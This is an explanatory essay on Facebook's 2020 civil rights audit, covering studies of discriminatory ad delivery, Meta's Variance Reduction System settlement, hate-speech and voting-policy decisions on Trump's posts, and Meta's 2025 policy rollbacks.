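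The new tool could produce audiences skewed by sex without using data on sex, because Facebook built the audiences from similarities in online behavior, and men and women behave somewhat differently online. For example, if the women on a list tend to follow certain pages, software that looks for other people who follow those pages will mostly find women. Removing one such clue does little good when there are hundreds of others, and several weak clues together can work almost as well as the missing data.

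The researchers also posed as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff, using a list of Facebook's own employees as the staff. Men made up 88 percent of the people their job ad reached, compared with 54 percent when they started from a random list. An employer following all of Facebook's rules would have had no reason to expect this.

The evidence on race is weaker. A Special Ad Audience built from Black North Carolina voters contained 62 percent of a larger list of Black voters and 12 percent of a comparable list of white voters. But most people in these audiences were on neither list, and Sapiezynski and colleagues called the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement. The company had removed the fields it had promised to remove, but the remedy was inadequate.

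### The auditors and the algorithms

Most of the 2019 changes concerned ad targeting, and Murphy reported that civil rights advocates remained worried about ad delivery. Facebook had responded by holding workshops and consulting experts, which the auditors thought was generally good but not nearly urgent enough. They presented no measurements of their own on delivery, but cited the study of Special Ad Audiences and a pending federal housing charge.

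In their 2018 letter, Robinson and Gupta had complained that Facebook could not assure anyone that its engineers were looking for bias in its algorithms. The auditors reported that by 2020 the company had a Responsible AI team and a tool called Fairness Flow, which helped engineers look for gaps in the data used to train a model and compare how accurate the model's predictions were for different groups.

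Facebook gave the auditors two examples of this work. During India's 2019 election, it had used Fairness Flow to check whether a model for spotting political content was equally accurate across languages and regions, since an error could have left some regions with too few human reviewers. It had also used its fairness guidelines to improve the camera on Portal, its video-calling device, which had tracked people of some skin tones and genders less well. The audit covered only the main Facebook app in the United States, so neither example fell within its scope.

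An accuracy test can also miss unequal ad delivery. If men click more often than women on ads for lumber jobs, a model that predicts this can be equally accurate for both sexes and still keep the ads away from women. To catch this, Facebook would also need to check who sees the ads.

Fairness Flow was voluntary, not every team had access to it, and Facebook had used it only a limited number of times. In December 2019 the company also began a pilot that let product teams consult a small group of specialists about possible fairness problems, but a team had to notice the problem and choose to ask. The auditors said they could not judge whether any of the pilots worked, partly because the pilots were new and partly because Facebook had not given the auditors full access to the details.

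Race data was a harder problem because a company generally needs to know or estimate which users are Black to find out whether an algorithm treats them worse, and many people would not want Facebook to keep such a record. Facebook asked who should decide whether to collect this information, and when a company may infer it. It wanted broad discussions with policymakers and civil rights experts before going further, and said it was studying what Airbnb had done.

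These are reasonable questions, but they did not justify waiting. Ali and colleagues had already used public voter records to estimate race for a one-off test, and they spent a little over $8,500 on ads for the study. The auditors argued that Facebook could not wait for experts to agree, because they might never do so. They wanted three things that Facebook's pilots did not require: comprehensive guidance for every team that built models, regular tests of existing models, and mandatory bias training for those teams, starting when new employees joined.

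### The Justice Department's remedy

The change to ad delivery came from the government. In March 2019, the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in both ad targeting and delivery. The case went to the Justice Department, which sued the company, by then renamed Meta, on June 21, 2022 and settled the same day. This was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, according to Reuters (2022).

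The settlement cost Meta a trivial sum, but its other terms were significant. According to the Justice Department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and build a new system to correct how those ads were delivered. Meta called it the Variance Reduction System and later voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. Meta starts with the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all the ad views in that audience went to each group, for example women. This is the eligible ratio, E. As the housing ad runs, Meta calculates each group's share of the views of that ad, the delivery ratio, D. The gap between them,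 which the settlement calls variance (it is not the variance of statistics textbooks), is

variance = ½ × Σ |E − D|, added up over the groups.

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but women receive 60 percent of the ad's views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Meta would have to move a tenth of those views from women to men to close the gap.

It does this through the auction, where an ad's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. The system raises the bid to win more views among the group that has seen too little of the ad, or lowers it to win fewer among the group that has seen too much. The part of the system that makes this adjustment does not receive individual users' race or sex.

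To measure the gap by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and where they live, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. It does not keep the estimates in its user database. The settlement thus produced a working method for a problem Facebook was still discussing with experts in 2020.

The targets allow a good deal of error. For housing ads with more than 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10 percent or less in 91.7 percent of ads, and the variance by estimated race to 10 percent or less in 81 percent. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta had achieved 95.1 percent for sex and 85.5 percent for race between May and August 2024. Almost a third of these ads still had a racial variance above 5 percent, but Meta also met the target for that stricter threshold.

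Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and tested the method on made-up data. It could catch arithmetic mistakes, but it had little way to check whether the totals were right.

Imana and colleagues found the more basic problem that Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. The settlement counts views rather than people, so showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women counts as progress. Meta can also close a gap by showing the ad less to the group that sees it most. And because every ad counts equally, whether it has a thousand views or a million, Meta could concentrate on small advertisers. These weaknesses in the terms do not prove that Meta exploited them.

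The researchers ran pairs of identical ads, one with the correction and one without. The correction reduced variance but made it more expensive to reach each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same budget. They also tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group and cost less, so the extra expense came from Meta's design.

In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight and regular compliance reviews would last until June 27, 2026, a date that has now passed. Unless the court extended the settlement, and there is no sign that it did, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to a reviewer. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but anyone who suspects that ad delivery has become skewed again would have to prove it in a new case. The settlement never required the correction for job and credit ads.

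### College ads

The settlement and Meta's voluntary extension also left out education. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for three for-profit colleges that enroll many Black students with ads for three public universities that enroll few. They chose colleges that were not very selective and offered online degrees, so that grades and distance should matter little. Each pair ran at the same time to the same audience, half Black and half white. The researchers estimated race from location, as in the 2019 experiments, and repeated every test with the races swapped between areas.

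The for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests with neutral pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The difference was larger when the researchers used the colleges' own ads, which often showed students' faces. They then tested three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny. The audience for an ad for one of them, DeVry University, was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's ad.

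These gaps are much smaller than those in the job experiments, and Black users may be more likely to respond to a college that enrolls many Black students. But for-profit colleges have recruited Black students aggressively and left many of their students with heavy debts and poor job prospects. If Meta's software learns from that history, it will keep showing Black users ads for these colleges even after the colleges stop targeting them.

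The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group in Washington, sued Meta over this in February 2025, citing the study, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *New Lawsuit Challenges Big Tech Firm Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as the first against Meta over education ads and one of the few that concern ad delivery alone. The suit relies on the District of Columbia's civil rights and consumer protection laws, so it does not depend on the Justice Department's willingness to act.

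On July 24, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Meta discriminated. It does give the center a chance to demand Meta's internal records on ad delivery, which the researchers behind these studies did not have.

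## What did the audit conclude about moderation, and how did Robinson respond?

The auditors found that Facebook had written much better rules on hate speech and voting but had then declined to apply them to the president. Robinson agreed with most of this, but he went further and concluded that Facebook would never fix the problem voluntarily.

The auditors could recommend changes but could not make Facebook change a rule or remove a post, and they looked only at the main Facebook app in the United States. They also ran short of time, partly because the pandemic and the election repeatedly interrupted their work, so they described Facebook's work on harassment and privacy without assessing it in depth.

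### Hate speech and wrongful removals

The campaigners had long complained that Facebook left up threats and took down activists' posts. These problems are hard to fix together because a company that removes more posts will usually remove more by mistake.

Facebook tried to make its reviewers more accurate. In a six-month trial, some reviewers handled only a few kinds of violation instead of checking each post against every rule, and wrongly removed fewer posts. In another trial, reviewers answered a series of questions about a post before deciding whether it broke the rules, whereas they usually decided first and gave the reason afterward. Facebook planned to use the second method for all suspected hate speech in North America. It also gave reviewers clearer guidance on posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and narrowed a vague exception for humor to cover only satire.

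Users could now look up their past violations and see when a penalty would end. But people could still target activists by reporting everything they posted. With enough reports, a reviewer will eventually make a mistake, leaving the activist with a penalty and many appeals to file. The auditors wanted protection for accounts that attract many reports and often win on appeal. They persuaded Facebook to ban posts that called for harassing others, starting in July 2020, but someone who received hundreds of abusive comments still had to report them one at a time.

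Facebook's 2019 ban on white nationalism covered only posts that used the terms "white nationalism" or "white separatism," so people could promote the same ideology in other words. In 2019 the auditors asked Facebook to close this gap, but a year later it had not. Facebook pointed instead to the 350 employees who worked only on dangerous groups and individuals, and to the 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organized hate that it had removed in the first three months of 2020. Murphy wrote that the auditors could not interpret the removal figure without knowing how much hate Facebook had missed.

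The same problem affects a statistic Facebook favored, the share of removed hate speech that its software found before any user reported it. The company put that share at 89 percent, up from 65 percent a year earlier. Zuckerberg quoted the figure to Robinson at their July meeting. In an interview for The New York Times' *When a Critic Met Facebook* (2020), Robinson compared it to a carmaker boasting that 89 percent of its seatbelts worked.

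That comparison is too favorable to Facebook. Suppose users put up 1,000 hateful posts, and Facebook removes 100 of them, 89 of which its software found first. Facebook can report that its software found 89 percent of the posts it removed, even though 900 are still up. Robinson asked the better question of what is slipping through, in an interview published as *Here's what civil rights leaders want from Facebook* (Ben-Achour, Conlon and Schroeder, 2020).

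### Voting rules and the president's posts

Facebook's rules on elections improved the most. By 2020 the company prohibited posts that said voters risked arrest or deportation, calls for coordinated interference, and calls to bring weapons to polling places. It had also banned ads that told Americans voting was useless, a tactic foreign operatives had used in 2016.

A similar policy for the 2020 census explicitly covered politicians. Robinson welcomed it but warned that it was "only as good as its enforcement and transparency." The first serious test came in March 2020, when Facebook took more than 24 hours to decide that a misleading Trump campaign ad broke the policy. Robinson said the damage was already done, and that Facebook should review such ads before running them. Facebook's enforcement did improve, and it later removed several public figures' false claims that only citizens could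 take part in the census.

When a user reported a post for "voter interference," Facebook usually did not send it to a human reviewer. It only watched for posts that drew many reports. Its reason was that very few of the reports it reviewed in 2018 had identified real violations, and most of the rest were about political opinions the user disliked. This saved reviewers' time, but it left users without a formal decision to appeal, so these cases could never reach the Oversight Board, the outside panel Facebook was setting up to rule on disputed posts.

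Trump's May 2020 posts tested Facebook's rule against misrepresenting how to vote or register. He called Nevada's mail ballots and Michigan's ballot applications illegal, although state officials had lawfully issued them. Facebook read this as an accusation against the officials, which its rules allowed. He also said that anyone living in California would get a ballot, "no matter who they are," although people had to register first. Facebook took this as shorthand for registered voters.

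The auditors were right about California. According to the post, ballots would go to people "no matter who they are," but only registered voters would get them, and someone who believed the post could have missed the chance to vote. Nevada and Michigan are closer calls, because people must be free to argue that an election official has broken the law, and sometimes they are right. The auditors answered that Facebook should distinguish opinions about what the voting rules ought to be from false claims that official ballots are illegal, since a voter who believes such a claim may not dare to use the ballot. Facebook's voting rights consultant agreed that the posts broke the rules.

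Facebook allowed Trump's post about looting and shooting because its policy on violence had an exception for warnings of state action. The auditors replied that police may not lawfully shoot people merely for looting, and that Zuckerberg had promised to remove posts that could lead to real violence, even from politicians. Over the following weeks, Facebook ran more than five ads suggesting that armed citizens could or should shoot looters or "ANTIFA terrorists." People saw the ads more than 200,000 times in total before Facebook removed them. Nobody can show that Trump's post inspired the ads, but Facebook agreed that they broke its rules, and its reviewers had missed them.

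Facebook had been paying for the auditors' advice on civil rights for two years, but in both cases the auditors got to speak to the decision-makers only after the decision had been made.

### Free expression

In his Georgetown address, Zuckerberg had argued that free expression drove social progress, including the civil rights movement, and that restrictions on speech tend to protect people who already have power. He thought voters should see what politicians say and judge it for themselves, and he later repeated that platforms should not be "arbiters of truth."

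This is a serious argument, since few people would want one executive to decide which of a candidate's claims the public may read. Robinson told the Times that no single person should control something people describe as a public square. The campaign for the audit had also begun with a complaint that Facebook was too quick to silence Korryn Gaines.

Murphy, a former ACLU official, objected that Facebook gave politicians more freedom of speech by exempting them from rules that applied to everyone else. She did not dispute the value of free speech, but called this "a hierarchy of speech." The exemption also favored the people best able to keep others from voting, since politicians have been among the worst perpetrators of voter suppression in American history.

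Facebook was already judging whether claims on other subjects were true. It removed false claims about COVID-19 that could cause physical harm, and false claims about the census no matter who made them. It could hardly say, then, that it was unable to judge false claims about ballots.

Facebook's best reply was that it rarely used its "newsworthiness" exception, which allowed it to leave up a politician's post that broke the rules. It had used the exception 15 times worldwide in the past year, including once in the United States, and said it did not cover voter interference. But the small number doesn't justify the decisions on Trump's posts, which stayed up because Facebook found that they broke no rules. The count also excludes every false claim that fact-checkers were not allowed to examine. And Facebook could still use the exception for a politician who called for keeping Muslims out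 of Congress.

### A task force and a vice president

The auditors wanted someone with civil rights expertise involved before Facebook made its decisions, though they did not expect it to get every one right. Facebook offered three things.

The Civil Rights Task Force, led by Sandberg, had met monthly since March 2019. Facebook would also hire a vice president for civil rights, who would help write content rules and could raise concerns with the executives in charge of them. Teams working on advertising, elections, algorithmic fairness and the News Feed would add civil rights questions to their existing product reviews.

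The auditors called these steps meaningful but insufficient. All but one of the product reviews were voluntary. The reviewers were often responsible for launching the product, so they had little reason to look for problems that would delay it. The auditors wanted mandatory reviews of every product by people who could stop a launch. They also thought the vice president would need a full team from the start and a guaranteed place "in the room" when executives decided cases like the Trump posts.

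Robinson and Gupta's November 2018 letter on behalf of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Color Of Change (2018) provides another standard for judging the offer.

| Request in November 2018 | What Facebook had granted by July 2020 |
|---|---|
| A Chief User Advocate among the most senior executives, working closely with civil rights groups | A vice president for civil rights, one level down |
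| A public review of how Facebook deals with civil rights violations | Three published audit reports, with limited analysis of harassment and privacy |
| A public report with recommendations and a timeline for carrying them out | A report with recommendations, and dates for some commitments but no overall timeline |
| A public-facing board committee or task force with enough support to ensure that Facebook carried out the recommendations | An internal task force of executives and managers |

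Facebook gave the most ground on disclosure and the least on control. Nobody outside the management could make it follow the auditors' advice.

Facebook was already building stronger oversight for privacy. Under a $5 billion settlement with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it had to review the privacy risks of every new product and create an independent committee of its board. It also had to hire an outside assessor, appoint compliance officers whom only the committee could remove, and have Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. Critics thought the settlement was too weak, but it required reviews and a board committee, which the auditors and Robinson had requested for civil rights without success.

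Sandberg responded in Facebook's statement the day the report came out, calling the audit "the beginning of the journey, not the end" and thanking the auditors for their candor. She acknowledged that some of their harshest criticism concerned Trump's posts, but she did not offer to reverse Facebook's decisions about them. She wrote that Facebook would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but "won't make every change they call for," without saying which ones it would reject.

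### Robinson's verdict

In the statement Color Of Change published that day, Robinson claimed several gains: a better appeals process, stronger policies on voter suppression and the census, and rules against white nationalists. He wrote that these changes proved Facebook's leaders lacked only "political will and courage." He valued the audit most as a public record of what Facebook had and had not done.

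He also wrote that Murphy "correctly assesses that Facebook's approach to civil rights is incremental and counterproductive." She had called it "too reactive and piecemeal." "Incremental" is a fair substitute for "piecemeal," but "counterproductive" is much harsher than "reactive" because it means that Facebook made things worse, not just that it acted late. Robinson attributed that opinion to Murphy, but it was his own. She did think that the decisions on Trump's posts seemed to "gut" policies she had helped to win, but she also listed about a dozen areas of progress.

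Robinson's main complaint was that Facebook had not created a civil rights position among its top executives. He considered the vice president post an important step, but only if the office had full resources. He told Ben-Achour and colleagues that Facebook had added the post in the "final hours" of the audit, during the boycott. He said in NPR's *Report Slams Facebook For 'Vexing And Heartbreaking Decisions' On Free Speech* that recommendations without action were "a road map without a vehicle."

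Robinson told the Times that the audit showed how broken Facebook's incentives were, and he repeated his objection to letting the policy department rule on politicians' posts. He said Facebook executives answered that he just didn't like Republicans. He replied that nobody whose main job was politics should make these decisions, but added that Kaplan's leanings would make it harder for Robinson's grandfather to vote. The first argument is much better, because a Democratic lobbyist in Kaplan's position would have had the same conflict of interest.

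He therefore saw his negotiations with Facebook as a stopgap. He said he was negotiating only because "we don't have the legislative and regulatory levers to pull right now." He wanted Facebook to enforce its existing rules before November, and he feared that Trump would claim victory early or send supporters to intimidate voters at the polls.

In October 2020, Robinson told the Knight Foundation that the Federal Trade Commission needed real power, because its fines cost Facebook no more than a piece of candy would cost a child. He also called for a strong government agency to look at new technology from a civil rights perspective, and for a system to certify the engineers who build it, as states license doctors and lawyers. His interviewer, Sam Gill, objected that builders and their customers agree that a building should stand up, but people don't agree on what a good social network does.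 Robinson replied that the lack of agreement made rules more necessary, because an industry that already agreed might not need them.

That does not quite answer Gill, since a regulator would still need a standard to enforce. Certification would also have missed the decisions that angered Robinson most, because executives, not engineers, made them. The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle than anything he mentioned. Congress can prohibit discrimination in housing ads and require companies to disclose more about how they enforce their rules, but it cannot simply order Facebook to take down hateful or misleading political speech that is legal. Robinson was right that Facebook needed outside pressure, but the law could put less pressure on its content moderation than he hoped.

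### Research the auditors did not see

Two weeks after the final report, NBC News reported on internal research at Instagram, which Facebook owned. According to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, the researchers found in 2019 that an automated system was about 50 percent more likely to disable accounts whose activity suggested a Black user than accounts whose activity suggested a white user. Managers told them to stop studying racial bias. The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram’s Algorithm Banned Black Users* adds that the result came from a test of proposed rules, and that Instagram later adopted a modified version but did not let its researchers test it. The company called the original method flawed. The audit did not cover Instagram, so Facebook had no clear duty to show the auditors this work.

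According to a November 2021 report in The Washington Post, the auditors had wanted to know which groups were targeted by hate speech on Facebook. Facebook told them that it did not record this, and they recommended that it start. But a large team at the company had finished a two-year study of the subject by December 2019, seven months before the auditors' final report.

The team had asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. But according to one internal document from April 2020, about 90 percent of the hate speech that Facebook's software took down consisted of insults to white people and men, though the period this covers is unclear. The software was good at catching common phrases like "men are pigs" but often missed the rarer, more vicious posts.

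The researchers proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech only against Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race, at least at first. Users could still report anything else, and Facebook would still delete threats against anyone. In February 2020 Kaplan and other executives rejected most of the plan. A document prepared for Kaplan warned of objections from "conservative partners."

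The executives also had a reasonable argument against the proposal, which would have stopped the software from automatically deleting abuse of women and Mexicans. Facebook told the Post that this was why Kaplan objected. The company later stopped automatically removing insults to white people, men and Americans. That made the system less lopsided, but it did not by itself catch more attacks on Black users.

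Facebook should have told the auditors about the study. It may have meant only that reviewers did not note the targeted group each time they removed a post, which would have been literally true. But the researchers had found that 55 percent of the content users reported as most harmful was aimed at Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people, and the auditors were asking for very similar information. Murphy said she was not alleging bad intent, but she said Facebook had clearly "collected some data along these lines." A spokesman said the company had approached the audit with "transparency and openness."

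Robinson told the Post that when he raised such problems, Facebook executives would deny them and ask, "Do you have data to support that?" The executives had some of that data themselves by the end of 2019.

### From 2021 to Meta's changes of 2025

In January 2021 Facebook hired Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer who had worked in the Obama administration, as its first vice president for civil rights. That November the company, now called Meta, published a progress report on the audit. Of the 117 recommendations, Meta said it had carried out 65, was working on 42, was still considering eight and had rejected two. The figures look good, but Meta compiled them itself, and a minor change to a help page counts as much as a rule about presidents.

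Facebook also changed its treatment of politicians, though only after the crisis Robinson had feared. Trump claimed victory on election night, and Facebook labeled his posts. It suspended him after his supporters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. In June it said it would no longer presume that politicians' posts were newsworthy, which removed one of the privileges Murphy had objected to, but politicians remained exempt from fact-checking.

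In January 2025 Meta abandoned much of what was left. On January 7 Kaplan, its new head of global affairs, announced that Meta would end its fact-checking program in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The auditors had recommended extending fact-checking to politicians, but now ordinary users' posts would no longer go to fact-checkers either. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules, for example to allow users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill. Its software would look for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. On January 10 the company ended its diversity programs, including its effort to buy from diverse suppliers, which the auditors had listed among the improvements of 2020.

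Kaplan justified the moderation changes by citing Zuckerberg's Georgetown speech, which Murphy had called a turning point for the company. In 2018 Robinson had asked Sandberg to fire Kaplan. Sandberg left Meta in 2022, and Kaplan now held one of its most senior positions.
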